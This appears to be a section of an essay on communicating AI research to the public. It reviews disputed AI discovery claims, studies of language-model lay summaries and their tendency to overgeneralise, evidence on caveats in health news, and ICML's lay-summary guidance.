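In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years. This time the company also published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Bloom, who had exposed the October claim. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reminded readers of the earlier embarrassment and pointed to these remarks as the difference.

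People who read only Weil's post in October 2025 believed that AI was solving famous open problems, which did not become true until some months later. The backlash was right about October, but it left people who read nothing else badly prepared for what happened in May. Bloom's explanation of a single word was the most useful part of the episode, because it showed readers both why the claim was wrong and why the search had still been worth doing. The second announcement named independent experts who had staked their reputations on the result, which gave non-specialists a way to judge it without any mathematics.

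### An enzyme system resembling CRISPR

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) covers a report published in September by Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Anthropic, about 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

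Anthropic presented the discovery as led by Claude. The figures it gave are impressive, since 950 agents working for 21 hours amount to nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. But they only measure how much searching the agents did. Who decided where to search and who recognised that the result was interesting matter more to the claim that an AI made a discovery. A specialist will take the comparison with CRISPR as a statement about how the enzymes look or how their genes are arranged, but most other people know CRISPR as a medical breakthrough and may expect another one.

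A dispute over credit followed. CNN reported the objections of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company had suggested.

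Anthropic had already addressed part of this. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, September 2026) reported the company's statement that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. If that is true, the Copenhagen team's work could not have reached the agents in either of those ways. Two groups searching for unusual enzymes can also find the same one independently. But the statement doesn't address Mestre's other suspicion, that biologists who know their field might have pointed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes without seeing anyone's transcripts.

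Readers could easily confuse whether Claude was the first to find the system with whether it worked without help. The Copenhagen team may have found the system first even if Claude later found it alone, and a new discovery could still owe most of its success to the people who designed the search. A record of the agents' instructions and of what people did between the steps would help to settle how much Claude did alone, but a count of agents and hours would not.

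The coverage mainly gave readers a second account, from someone who knew enough to question the first and had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's researchers would have had no reason to include Mestre's objections in a lay summary, which might have appeared before anyone outside the company had raised them. The journalists couldn't tell readers who was right, but they could tell them which parts of the story people disputed, which readers couldn't have learned from Anthropic's report alone.

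### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

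For most machine learning results, the main doubt about a popular account is whether the evidence supports the claim. Here the certificate settles that more firmly than peer review could. Lean accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier lines or from the basic assumptions of mathematics, whether a person, a machine or both wrote it. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is actually the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than reading the proof, because they only have to check the statement and the definitions behind it.

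A reader gets almost nothing else from the certificate. The Riemann hypothesis is famous for its connection to prime numbers, but it is not stated in terms of them. The hypothesis is that, apart from one well-understood set, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single straight line. The zeta function takes in one complex number and gives out another. A non-specialist could be completely confident that the hypothesis is true and still have no idea why anyone cares about it.

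Understanding AI tells readers that the conjecture is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Outsiders need to know this first, and a writer can make it concrete with very little mathematics. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies a limit on how large such errors can be. At one million the limit is about 550, and there is a limit even for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

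An explanation can also prevent misunderstandings that a certificate, in this case 17 million lines of Lean, can't. Many people have heard that prime numbers protect bank payments, and might fear that the proof has made those payments insecure. But knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't give anyone a method for breaking a code, and people looking for such a method could always assume it was true and work from there.

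The certificate also does not record who did what. The headline in Understanding AI credits a mathematician, while the text explains that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) names the model first in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Readers who want to know what AI can now do need this history as much as they need the theorem. A proof that a model finds after a mathematician has chosen the approach is evidence of a different ability from the same proof found by the model alone. As with the enzymes, outsiders depend on what the people involved choose to tell them, although here Alpöge was open about guiding the work.

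The proof was later shortened, though it had no error to correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November, which is less than a two-hundredth of the length. The shorter version did not make the theorem more certain, because it was already proved, but it helps people who want to understand the argument. At one line per second, without breaks, the original would take 197 days to read and the shorter version about 21 hours.

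Someone can read every line of a Lean proof without understanding it. A mathematician who explains a proof picks out the few ideas that make it work, shows where the obvious approaches fail and points to other problems that the ideas might solve. Lean checks routine calculations and decisive insights in the same way, since both have to be right. A popular account of why the Riemann hypothesis is true therefore depends on mathematicians who have studied the proof and can tell journalists which steps matter. STOC requires authors to explain their papers on video to try to ensure that such people exist. With the certificate, readers don't have to trust the author that the theorem is true, but they still have to trust whoever explains what it means.

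## Can language models write lay summaries as well as people?

A language model can write a lay summary in seconds, so a conference could offer one for every paper at almost no cost. Readability formulas usually rate these summaries as easier to read than ones written by people, but experiments have variously found that readers learn more, less or the same amount from them. The models are weakest at staying faithful to the paper, and they often make its conclusions broader. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and biology, and none of the comprehension tests focused on machine-learning papers.

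### Ease of reading

Markowitz, who found that authors' significance statements in *PNAS* were barely easier to read than their abstracts, also had OpenAI's GPT-4 write statements from 800 of the abstracts. The prompt followed the journal's guidance to authors, with a limit of 120 words and a scientist from another field as the intended reader. Common words made up 75.5% of GPT-4's text, compared with 69.8% of the authors'. GPT-4's statements also scored about five points higher on the Flesch readability scale, but their average was still only about 18, far below the plain English threshold of 60.

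Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, found the opposite for very short summaries. They collected 35,626 summaries, mostly one sentence long, that researchers had added to the reference lists of biomedical review articles. They had five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, summarise the same papers' abstracts. The researchers' summaries scored as slightly easier to read than the abstracts, but every model's summaries scored as harder.

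| Writer | Average words | Words per sentence | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 25 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Original abstracts | 192 | 26 | 16.2 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 33 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 28 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 26 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 25 | 22.9 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 38 | 23.8 |

The formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word per sentence, so sentence length accounts for about six of the 8.5 grades between gpt-oss and the researchers. DeepSeek-R1's sentences were only slightly longer than the researchers', so its higher grade must come mostly from longer words. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models used too much jargon. The models also exceeded their target length, and Qwen3's average is so high because some of its summaries were extremely long.

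This result conflicts with Markowitz's less than it seems to. Lyu and Ke gave the models five examples to imitate, all notes that researchers had written for other researchers, whereas Markowitz told GPT-4 to write for outsiders. A model can shorten specialist text without making it plainer.

### What readers understood

Markowitz then tested GPT-4's statements on 250 Americans. Each person read five statements, drawn at random from 20 pairs of GPT-4 and *PNAS* versions. After each one, they answered a multiple-choice question and, on a new page, summarised the study in their own words. Their combined scores on the two tasks were higher for the GPT-4 versions, and the difference was clearest in the written summaries.

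The design favoured GPT-4 in two ways. Markowitz chose the pairs in which GPT-4's version used more common words than the other by the widest margin, so they weren't typical of the 800. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also graded the readers' summaries. They weren't told which version each person had read, but they may have given higher grades to summaries containing phrases that readers had picked up from GPT-4.

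Easier statements also affected what people thought of the scientists. In an earlier experiment with 274 people and five pairs of texts, readers of GPT-4's versions rated the author as more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. In the later experiment, with 20 pairs, only the difference in intelligence was statistically significant. In both experiments, people were more inclined to think a human had written GPT-4's simple text than the scientists' complicated one.

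Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, also used GPT-4 but got the opposite result on comprehension. They took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written lay summaries and had GPT-4 write six more for each. It wrote four to target one quality each (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one to target all four, and one with no special aim. The readers, 150 American crowd workers without medical training, answered three multiple-choice questions per summary, on why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found.

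Readers gave the human and machine versions similar ratings, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. GPT-4's versions scored as easier to read on three readability formulas, so a journal that relied on formulas and ratings would have missed the difference in comprehension. The prompts made little difference, and GPT-4's "simple" version got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

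This result warrants caution. The comparison used all 1,346 complete responses, but only 459 passed the checks for attention and a plausible completion time. Guo and colleagues report that the stricter set showed the same overall patterns. In 134 responses the worker claimed to be an expert on the topic, and in 69 of those every answer was wrong. Some of these workers were probably clicking through without reading, as in the experiments by August and colleagues. Careless answers would normally hide a difference between texts rather than create one, but they make the size of the difference hard to trust. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions. If it drew them from the human summaries, readers of those summaries would have had an advantage.

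### The Galway trial

The most careful comparison is a randomised trial from the University of Galway. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) gave 453 adults three summaries of Cochrane reviews. One group read the published versions, and the other read versions that ChatGPT had drafted and people had checked. According to the trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), the researchers planned to use reviews published after the model's training data ended, so that the model couldn't have seen the human summaries.

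Readers of the AI-assisted summaries answered 88.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.0% for readers of the published ones. The confidence interval for the difference extended about two percentage points either way, well within the ten-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Trust was also about the same, at 3.98 out of 5 for the AI-assisted summaries and 3.91 for the published ones. The AI-assisted summaries were easier to read on the Flesch scale, averaging 63 compared with 50.

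Readers couldn't tell which summaries involved AI. They attributed 56.3% of the AI-assisted summaries and 55.4% of the human-written ones to an AI system with expert review.

The similar comprehension scores are limited evidence that ChatGPT writes lay summaries as well as people. Scores were near 90%, which left little room for one text to do better than another. Everyone also read about the same three reviews, so the narrow confidence interval reflects the number of readers, not the variety of research. Most importantly, the trial tested ChatGPT together with its human editors. The registered procedure allowed up to three rounds of revision by healthcare experts, followed by a review by a member of the public.

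Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 summaries by ChatGPT-4o with 18 by people. Assessors who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's version for submission 64% of the time, and only 20% correctly identified ChatGPT's text. These results don't measure what a patient would learn from the summaries.

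### Summaries tailored to one reader

A language model can also write a different summary for each reader, which no editorial staff could do for thousands of papers. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 laypeople. Each person first read three expert-written Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about each abstract, and the model then used the conversation to write them a personal summary.

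The average comprehension score was 9.83 with the personal summaries and 9.03 with the experts' versions. Scores rose for 27 people and fell for 13. People also rated the personal summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, especially how well the text explained unfamiliar ideas. But the correlation between people's ratings and their comprehension scores was close to zero.

Tailoring may not explain all of the improvement. People had already discussed the abstract with a chatbot before they read the personal summary, so they had two chances to learn the same material. They also always read the experts' summaries first and could have improved with practice. The results include only the 50 people who stayed to the end, out of 83 who completed the first stage, and those 50 may have been unusually keen. In a fairer test, two groups would question the chatbot, and only one would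 then receive a tailored text.

Chan and colleagues studied the drawbacks of personalizing summaries in a separate experiment without readers. They gave five models information about each participant, such as health knowledge and interests, and checked the resulting summaries. GPT-5.2 covered 55% of the explanations a participant had asked for when it had that person's profile, up from 33% without it. But the share of its added explanations that the checkers could confirm in the medical literature fell from 64% to 51%. Claims about the study itself remained more reliable, and the share supported by the abstract fell only from 98% to 95%.

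An unconfirmed explanation isn't necessarily false, because each check looked at only five short extracts from the literature. GPT-5.2 also did the checking, although medical annotators validated its judgments on a sample. The direction of the result still makes sense, because a model has to add things that aren't in the abstract to tailor a text, and each addition could introduce a mistake that the reader can't spot.

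Some models also reinforced biases about social groups. This happened in 6.5% of summaries by the small model Qwen3-4B when it received the profile as a first-person life story, but never with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

### Why the comprehension results differ

| Study | Machine text | Human text | Readers learned more from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | GPT-4, from the abstract | Authors' statements in *PNAS* | GPT-4 |
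| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4, from the abstract | Lay summaries from biomedical journals | People |
| Devane and colleagues | ChatGPT, with human checking | Cochrane summaries | Neither |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, after a conversation | Cochrane summaries | GPT-5.2 |

The first two studies used the same model, so a difference in the model's ability can't explain why they disagree. The human texts it was compared with probably matter more. *PNAS* authors write their statements for other scientists, so a model can easily write something plainer. The human summaries in Guo and colleagues' study were meant for the public and were shorter than GPT-4's.

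The questions differed too. Markowitz used only questions that readers could answer from either version of a text, while Guo and colleagues asked about methods, which a summary might leave out. Both studies tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, with particular prompts, so their results can't establish what language models in general can do. Repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment with a current model would be inexpensive and more useful than another survey of which version people like.

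### Conclusions that grow

Readers who understand a summary can still be misled if it is wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for summaries that drew broader conclusions than the original texts. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals.

They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

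- It described a whole category without a quantity or limit, as in "statins reduce heart attacks".
- It put a result in the present tense, as a lasting truth and not something that happened in one study.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract, for instance, reported that an operation on leg veins was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully in patients with no other surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Calling it effective is a much bigger claim, because surgeons can complete an operation successfully without it helping the patient.

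The table shows what share of 100 medical abstracts, and of the newer models' summaries of them, contain a broad conclusion. Some prompts asked only for a summary, while others also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
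| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and DeepSeek's rate nearly doubled. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy might have made it more likely, much as people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it. Nobody has tested this explanation. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped, but most people use chatbots through a website that doesn't let them change it.

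People did better on the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared machine summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the machine summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a broad conclusion. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had one, about 68% of the machine summaries would. The experts were writing for other doctors, though, and a university press office might have been less careful.

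A broad conclusion can be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a shift from "coffee did not cause" to "coffee does not cause" as a broader claim, although many careful writers would make the same change, and they didn't judge whether the evidence justified it. A lay summary also has to tell readers what a result means for them, which is hard to do using only the past tense. The figures are therefore better evidence that models leave out the limits of a finding than that they tell readers something false.

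Yet laypeople do seem to read more into such sentences than scientists intend. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how widely research conclusions applied and how credible they were. When a conclusion had no qualifier, laypeople thought it applied more widely and was more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave higher ratings still. This fits the models' tendency to produce such sentences, though survey answers don't show that a chatbot believes anything. A scientist checking a draft might let "the drug prevents infection" pass because they mentally add "in the patients we studied", but a lay reader would not add it.

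### When the abstract is the source

Many summaries are based on an abstract that overstates the result. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had one of OpenAI's open models rate the strength of each paper's main claim in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model given only the abstract can summarize it accurately and still give readers too much confidence in the finding.

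Machine-learning abstracts also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* reports that the use of words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. For abstracts of 156 words, about the average in computer science, that is a drop from one such word in every three or four abstracts to one in every four or five. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed about as common. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI writing tools removed some of the caution. A language model writing a lay summary may therefore be working from an abstract that has already lost caveats to another model.

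### Tests of models from 2026

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested more recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. One of their five text collections pairs research papers with popular science articles, and the others range from Chinese fiction to European law. Annotators who didn't know who or what had written each summary ranked the human summaries above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

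Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured machines because they asked for a single overall preference, which rewards smooth prose. But the human summaries also ranked first overall in this study, so the quality of the human texts must matter too.

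The results for popular science show how hard it is to measure faithfulness. When automatic checkers compared each summary only with the paper, the human versions scored below the average for the models. Popular science writers add background that isn't in the paper, which the checkers marked as invented. When the checkers could also search outside sources, the human versions scored higher than the models' versions. Any journal that checks lay summaries against the paper alone will have the same problem.

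Recent models look better on a different kind of test. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no false or distorted statements in 75 answers, though a sample that small can't rule out an error in about one answer in 25. Their answers often left out sample size, the country where the study took place and possible errors in the papers, which readers need to know to judge how far a result applies. Writing a lay summary is also harder than answering a specific question, because the model has to decide what belongs in 200 words.

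The two 2026 studies don't really conflict. A model can avoid stating anything false and still leave out the facts that limit a claim.

### Automatic scores as judges

Researchers who develop summarising systems can't recruit readers for every version, so they rely on automatic scores. Older scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Newer ones use language models to compare meanings or estimate how well the sentences fit together.

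Guo and colleagues checked whether ten such scores predicted how many questions readers answered correctly, and only QAEval did so significantly. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and tests whether a program can find the answers in the summary. Its better result makes sense because it resembles a comprehension test. Even so, it predicted readers' results no better than their own ratings of the summary did.

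Im and Färber found a case where automatic scores would lead developers to prefer uncorrected summaries to corrected ones. They compared GPT-4o-mini's simplified summaries of language-processing papers with versions that computer scientists had corrected. The uncorrected versions scored 0.95 and the corrected ones 0.35 on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measured overlap with the original summary. The experts had reworded the text more, which lowers the score whether the changes are corrections or mistakes.

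Developers still draw conclusions from these scores. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, had two small models write biomedical lay summaries from either the abstract or the whole paper. Based on 11 automatic measures, they concluded that the abstract was enough and gave better results overall. None of their four relevance measures predicted comprehension in Guo and colleagues' study. No people read the summaries, and the result does not address Thelwall's concern about abstracts that overstate the finding.

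### What human checking adds

Checkers corrected numerical errors in ChatGPT's drafts before any participant in the Galway trial saw them, so we can't tell from the near-identical comprehension scores how the raw drafts would have done. In an early test from 2023, *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, reviewers judged that three of ten machine-written summaries of health evidence reviews had major errors because they misstated the total number of participants. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but lay readers can't tell when a number in fluent prose is wrong.

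Different checkers catch different problems. The paper's authors can spot a wrong number or a misused term fastest, which would suit a conference like ICML, where they already write the summaries. They are less likely to object to an overly broad claim, particularly if their own abstract makes it. A researcher outside the team is better placed to ask which models and tasks the claim covers. Only someone who doesn't know the field can tell whether the text makes sense to an outsider, which is presumably why the Galway procedure ended with a member of the public.

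The Galway team has since registered a second trial, which compares AI-assisted podcasts with written Cochrane summaries (ISRCTN, *Helping people understand health research*). It is still unclear whether machine drafting saves work, and Devane and colleagues call for a formal study of the time and resources involved. Three rounds of expert review plus a public reader could easily take longer than the few hours an experienced writer needs to write a summary.

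## Can a summary be both easy and accurate?

A summary can be both easy to read and accurate, although writers often assume they must trade one for the other. It can leave out most of a paper as long as readers come away with the right idea of what the researchers found, how certain it is and how widely it applies. Getting these points right may take only an extra clause, whereas August and colleagues needed about 1,000 words to keep nearly all of a paper's facts in plain language.

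That clause could still make readers understand less, make them lose interest, or take space the writer needs for something else. Psychologists at Cardiff University, including several who had measured exaggeration in British health news, tested for the first two effects by adding caveats to news stories and press releases.

### Caveats and readers' interest

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, had 164 people read nine short news stories adapted from real press releases. One reported that a dose of testosterone made people worse at telling what others were thinking or feeling. Some readers saw the story alone, some saw it with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and some saw it with a specific caveat, which added that the task was simple and captured only part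 of the skill. About half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100, and the rest rated how interesting the stories were.

The general caveat lowered perceived confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Neither changed interest by even half a point. Another 99 people rated how easy the stories were to understand. Their average rating was 82 without a caveat and 81 with either kind.

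To check that their interest question could detect a difference, Bott and colleagues chose some stories they expected young adults to like and others they expected to bore them. The appealing stories scored 10 points higher for interest, while caveats made a difference of 0.2 points. When they combined their three experiments on interest, the data were about ten times as likely if caveats have no effect as if they have an effect of the size psychologists usually look for.

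The participants were paid and clicked through each story to the end, where the caveat usually was, so their ratings can't show whether someone reading on a phone would have stopped earlier.

Even caveats that made no sense lowered perceived confidence. In one version of the testosterone story, the words "One caveat to the findings" introduced an irrelevant remark about activity in a part of the brain. Across the stories, such caveats produced a 6-point drop, but similar remarks introduced as exciting news did not lower confidence. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't follow it. But the result also means that the confidence ratings show only that readers noticed a cautious tone, not that they understood what the study had failed to establish, which someone deciding whether to act on it would need to know.

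In the last experiment, 29 postgraduate journalism students had 40 minutes to pick newsworthy press releases. Explicit caveats that a study couldn't show cause and effect made no significant difference to their choices. Of the 323 reasons the students gave for their decisions about releases with caveats, only 17 concerned the caveat or the need for more research. But all 17 were reasons for rejecting a release, so a caveat may occasionally keep a story from being chosen. Working editors might also be less patient than students.

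### A trial with real press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested caution on the press itself. Nine British press offices, at universities, journals and research funders, sent them 312 health press releases shortly before publication. The researchers randomly chose what to suggest for each:

- matching the main claims to the evidence, so that an observational study of wine might report that drinking it "may increase" cancer risk, while an experiment could state the effect directly
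- adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect
- both changes
- an irrelevant change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage"

The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Adams and colleagues then collected 2,257 resulting news items. The people who coded them didn't know what the researchers had suggested.

The first two columns of figures below compare the randomised groups. The last two compare the releases by what they actually contained, regardless of randomisation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

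| Outcome | Change suggested | Not suggested | Release had the feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56%* | 52% | 60%* | 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67%* | 39% |
| News stated whether the study could show causation | 15% | 10% | 20%* | under 1% |
| Release got coverage (matched claims) | 55% | 55% | about 60% | about 60% |
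| Release got coverage (statement on causation) | 53% | 56% | 66%* | 52% |

The differences between the randomised groups are small, partly because the researchers changed so few releases. They meant to match the claims to the evidence in 144 releases, but 55 already had matching claims, 30 made no causal claim, and press offices rejected the suggested changes to another 24. That left 35 releases with changed claims.

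The figures on causation statements suggest that the two kinds of comparison agree. About 40% of releases contained such a statement when the researchers had suggested one, and 17% when they hadn't, a gap of 23 percentage points. If about 20% of news stories repeat a statement that appears in the release, and almost none include one otherwise, the news should differ by

0.23 × 20 = 4.6 percentage points

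The actual difference was 5 points, which wasn't statistically significant but is about what one would expect if journalists were copying the statements from the releases. However, four in five stories dropped the statement.

The one significant randomised result is less convincing. Press offices accepted only nine changes to headlines. News headlines matched the evidence 62% of the time when the researchers had suggested both changes, but only 49% when they had suggested only matching the claims, slightly below the control group's 52%.

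Press officers may care most about coverage. Caution didn't measurably reduce it, although the margin of error for matched claims allows for a loss of about nine points. Releases that contained a statement on causation got more coverage. Sumner and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern, in which 63% of releases with a caveat about causation got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Neither comparison was randomised, so the releases with caveats may have described better studies or come from better press offices.

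### What may not carry over to AI

Adams and colleagues' rule was to use "may" for findings from observational studies and direct claims for findings from experiments. Machine-learning papers mostly report experiments, so the rule would allow nearly all their claims to be stated directly. The usual problem with these claims is that they are too broad, which "may" doesn't fix. "Language models may fail at diagnosis" is still a claim about all language models, even if the researchers tested only one.

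A caveat about AI research can raise expectations as well as lower them. In health news, a caveat nearly always makes a treatment or a danger sound less certain. But when an AI system has failed a test, the necessary caveat may be that a newer system, or the same one with tools, could pass. A reader who notices only a cautious tone won't know whether to expect more of AI or less.

Adams and colleagues think journalists respond more to how confident a claim sounds than to the type of study, so they expect their results to apply to other kinds of limitations. That is plausible but untested. The press offices in the trial had volunteered, and many had already become more cautious before it started. Companies that sell AI systems have more to lose by including a caveat.

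SciComm Bites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment by Ratcliffe and Wicke in which news about a study was more credible when the scientists who conducted it disclosed its limits. Disclosure by outside scientists didn't have the same benefit. Researchers who write their own summaries may therefore gain credibility by admitting their study's weaknesses themselves.

A useful caveat gives a specific reason why a result might not hold elsewhere. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticises stock phrases such as "a single study showed", which can still leave a result sounding too certain. "More research is needed" has the same defect, since it is true of every paper.

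A caveat should also be close to the claim it qualifies. According to *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, press officers care that a caveat is included, but not necessarily where it appears, although journalists doubt that people read whole articles. Even in a 200-word summary, anyone who quotes a single sentence will leave out a caveat in the next one.

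### ICML's formula

ICML prepared its guidance with a science communication adviser at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guidance's formula of problem, solution and impact has no step for limits or the strength of the evidence, and none of the five tips that follow covers either.

There is a reasonable case for giving authors a simple formula for lay summaries. Most have never written for the public, and a formula they can remember is more useful to them than a long checklist. They have 200 words to explain an unfamiliar problem to someone who may stop after the first sentence. A summary that begins with qualifications could lose that reader before reaching the result. Readers who want the details can easily open the full paper.

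Unlike a film trailer, which leads to a film the viewer can watch, a lay summary leads to a paper that most of its intended readers can't follow, so the summary may be their last chance to learn the result's limits. Bott's experiments also weaken the worry about losing readers, at least for a caveat that follows the main finding.

The word limit also leaves more room than it seems to. The two summaries ICML offers as models run to about 150 and 170 words, under a limit of 200, yet neither makes the scope of the result clear.

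The impact step creates another problem, because authors usually have less evidence about impact than about any other part of their work. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that machine-learning researchers should have to spell out and defend the social benefits they claim. It contrasts claims that facial recognition was approaching human-level performance with the case of Robert Williams, whom American police wrongly arrested after a recognition error. ICML collects lay summaries after peer review, so reviewers cannot question whether a promised benefit is likely.

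Some of ICML's tips could help or hurt accuracy. It tells authors to remove unnecessary words, "starting with adjectives". This would remove "groundbreaking", but a careless editor could also cut "simulated", "small" and "English-language". The advice to use metaphors "whenever you can" encourages comparisons like the misleading one with a student's homework in the memorization paper's summary. But ICML also warns authors not to be so general that the summary could describe any other paper at the conference, and following that advice would require them to say what they tested.

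Adding a question about limits looks practical. ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, require papers to include a limitations section. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examined 16,067 of their papers and found 95 without one. Fifty of those discussed their limitations elsewhere, so only 45, or about 0.3%, didn't discuss them at all. This shows that researchers will write a required section, though some will fill it with platitudes. ICML could ask, "What did you test, and where might the result not hold?" Many authors could answer in one sentence, and a volunteer could quickly check that an answer was there.

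### Other advice, and words like "reason"

AIhub's *How to avoid hype when promoting your AI research* (2021) covers most of what ICML leaves out. Under its ten tips, compiled by the site's trustees, researchers should be clear about the limitations of their experiments and avoid "general", "best" and "first" unless they can give supporting context. They should also explain what data and hardware they used, report whether the community has validated the result, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.

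No author could follow all ten tips in 200 words. AIhub wrote them for publicity in general, including blog posts, which have room for a paragraph on computing costs and a picture from the experiment. For a lay summary, the tips on limitations and superlatives are the most useful because they affect what readers think the result is. The tip on conflicts of interest would matter for a company's paper, but the conference could print the authors' employers next to the summary without using any of the 200 words.

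AIhub also tells researchers not to describe AI as if it were human, unless the research is about people. Taken literally, this would rule out the term "machine learning". Wilson's guide to talking with journalists is more flexible. Specialists have used "learn", "read" and "predict" for decades without implying that a program thinks, but they disagree about whether a language model can "understand" or "reason". Outsiders can't tell which words are routine and which are contested. They may also infer from the word "hallucinates" that a language model is thinking, as a person who hallucinates presumably is, but researchers don't agree that it is.

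Wilson recommends that researchers explain what such a word means in context, or replace it if a plainer one will do. Describing the benchmark often helps. "The model reasons better" could mean many things. "The model solved more school maths problems" is only three words longer, and readers can learn from it what happened and decide whether to call it reasoning.

Wilson advises researchers not to simply correct members of the public who use human terms for AI. People talk this way about lamps and umbrellas too, so researchers should acknowledge that the shorthand is natural and then explain what the technology can't do. This is sensible in an interview, where the journalist can ask another question. Someone writing a summary should be stricter, because readers can't ask for clarification.

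Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) put "attributing agency to AI" first in a checklist of pitfalls in AI journalism. They object to descriptions of AI acting independently of human supervision, such as a newspaper sentence about AI starting to "take over" repetitive classroom tasks like grading. That advice is dated, because AI agents now work for hours with little supervision, as in Anthropic's enzyme search. A writer can describe what an agent did, but should add who set the task and who checked the outcome.

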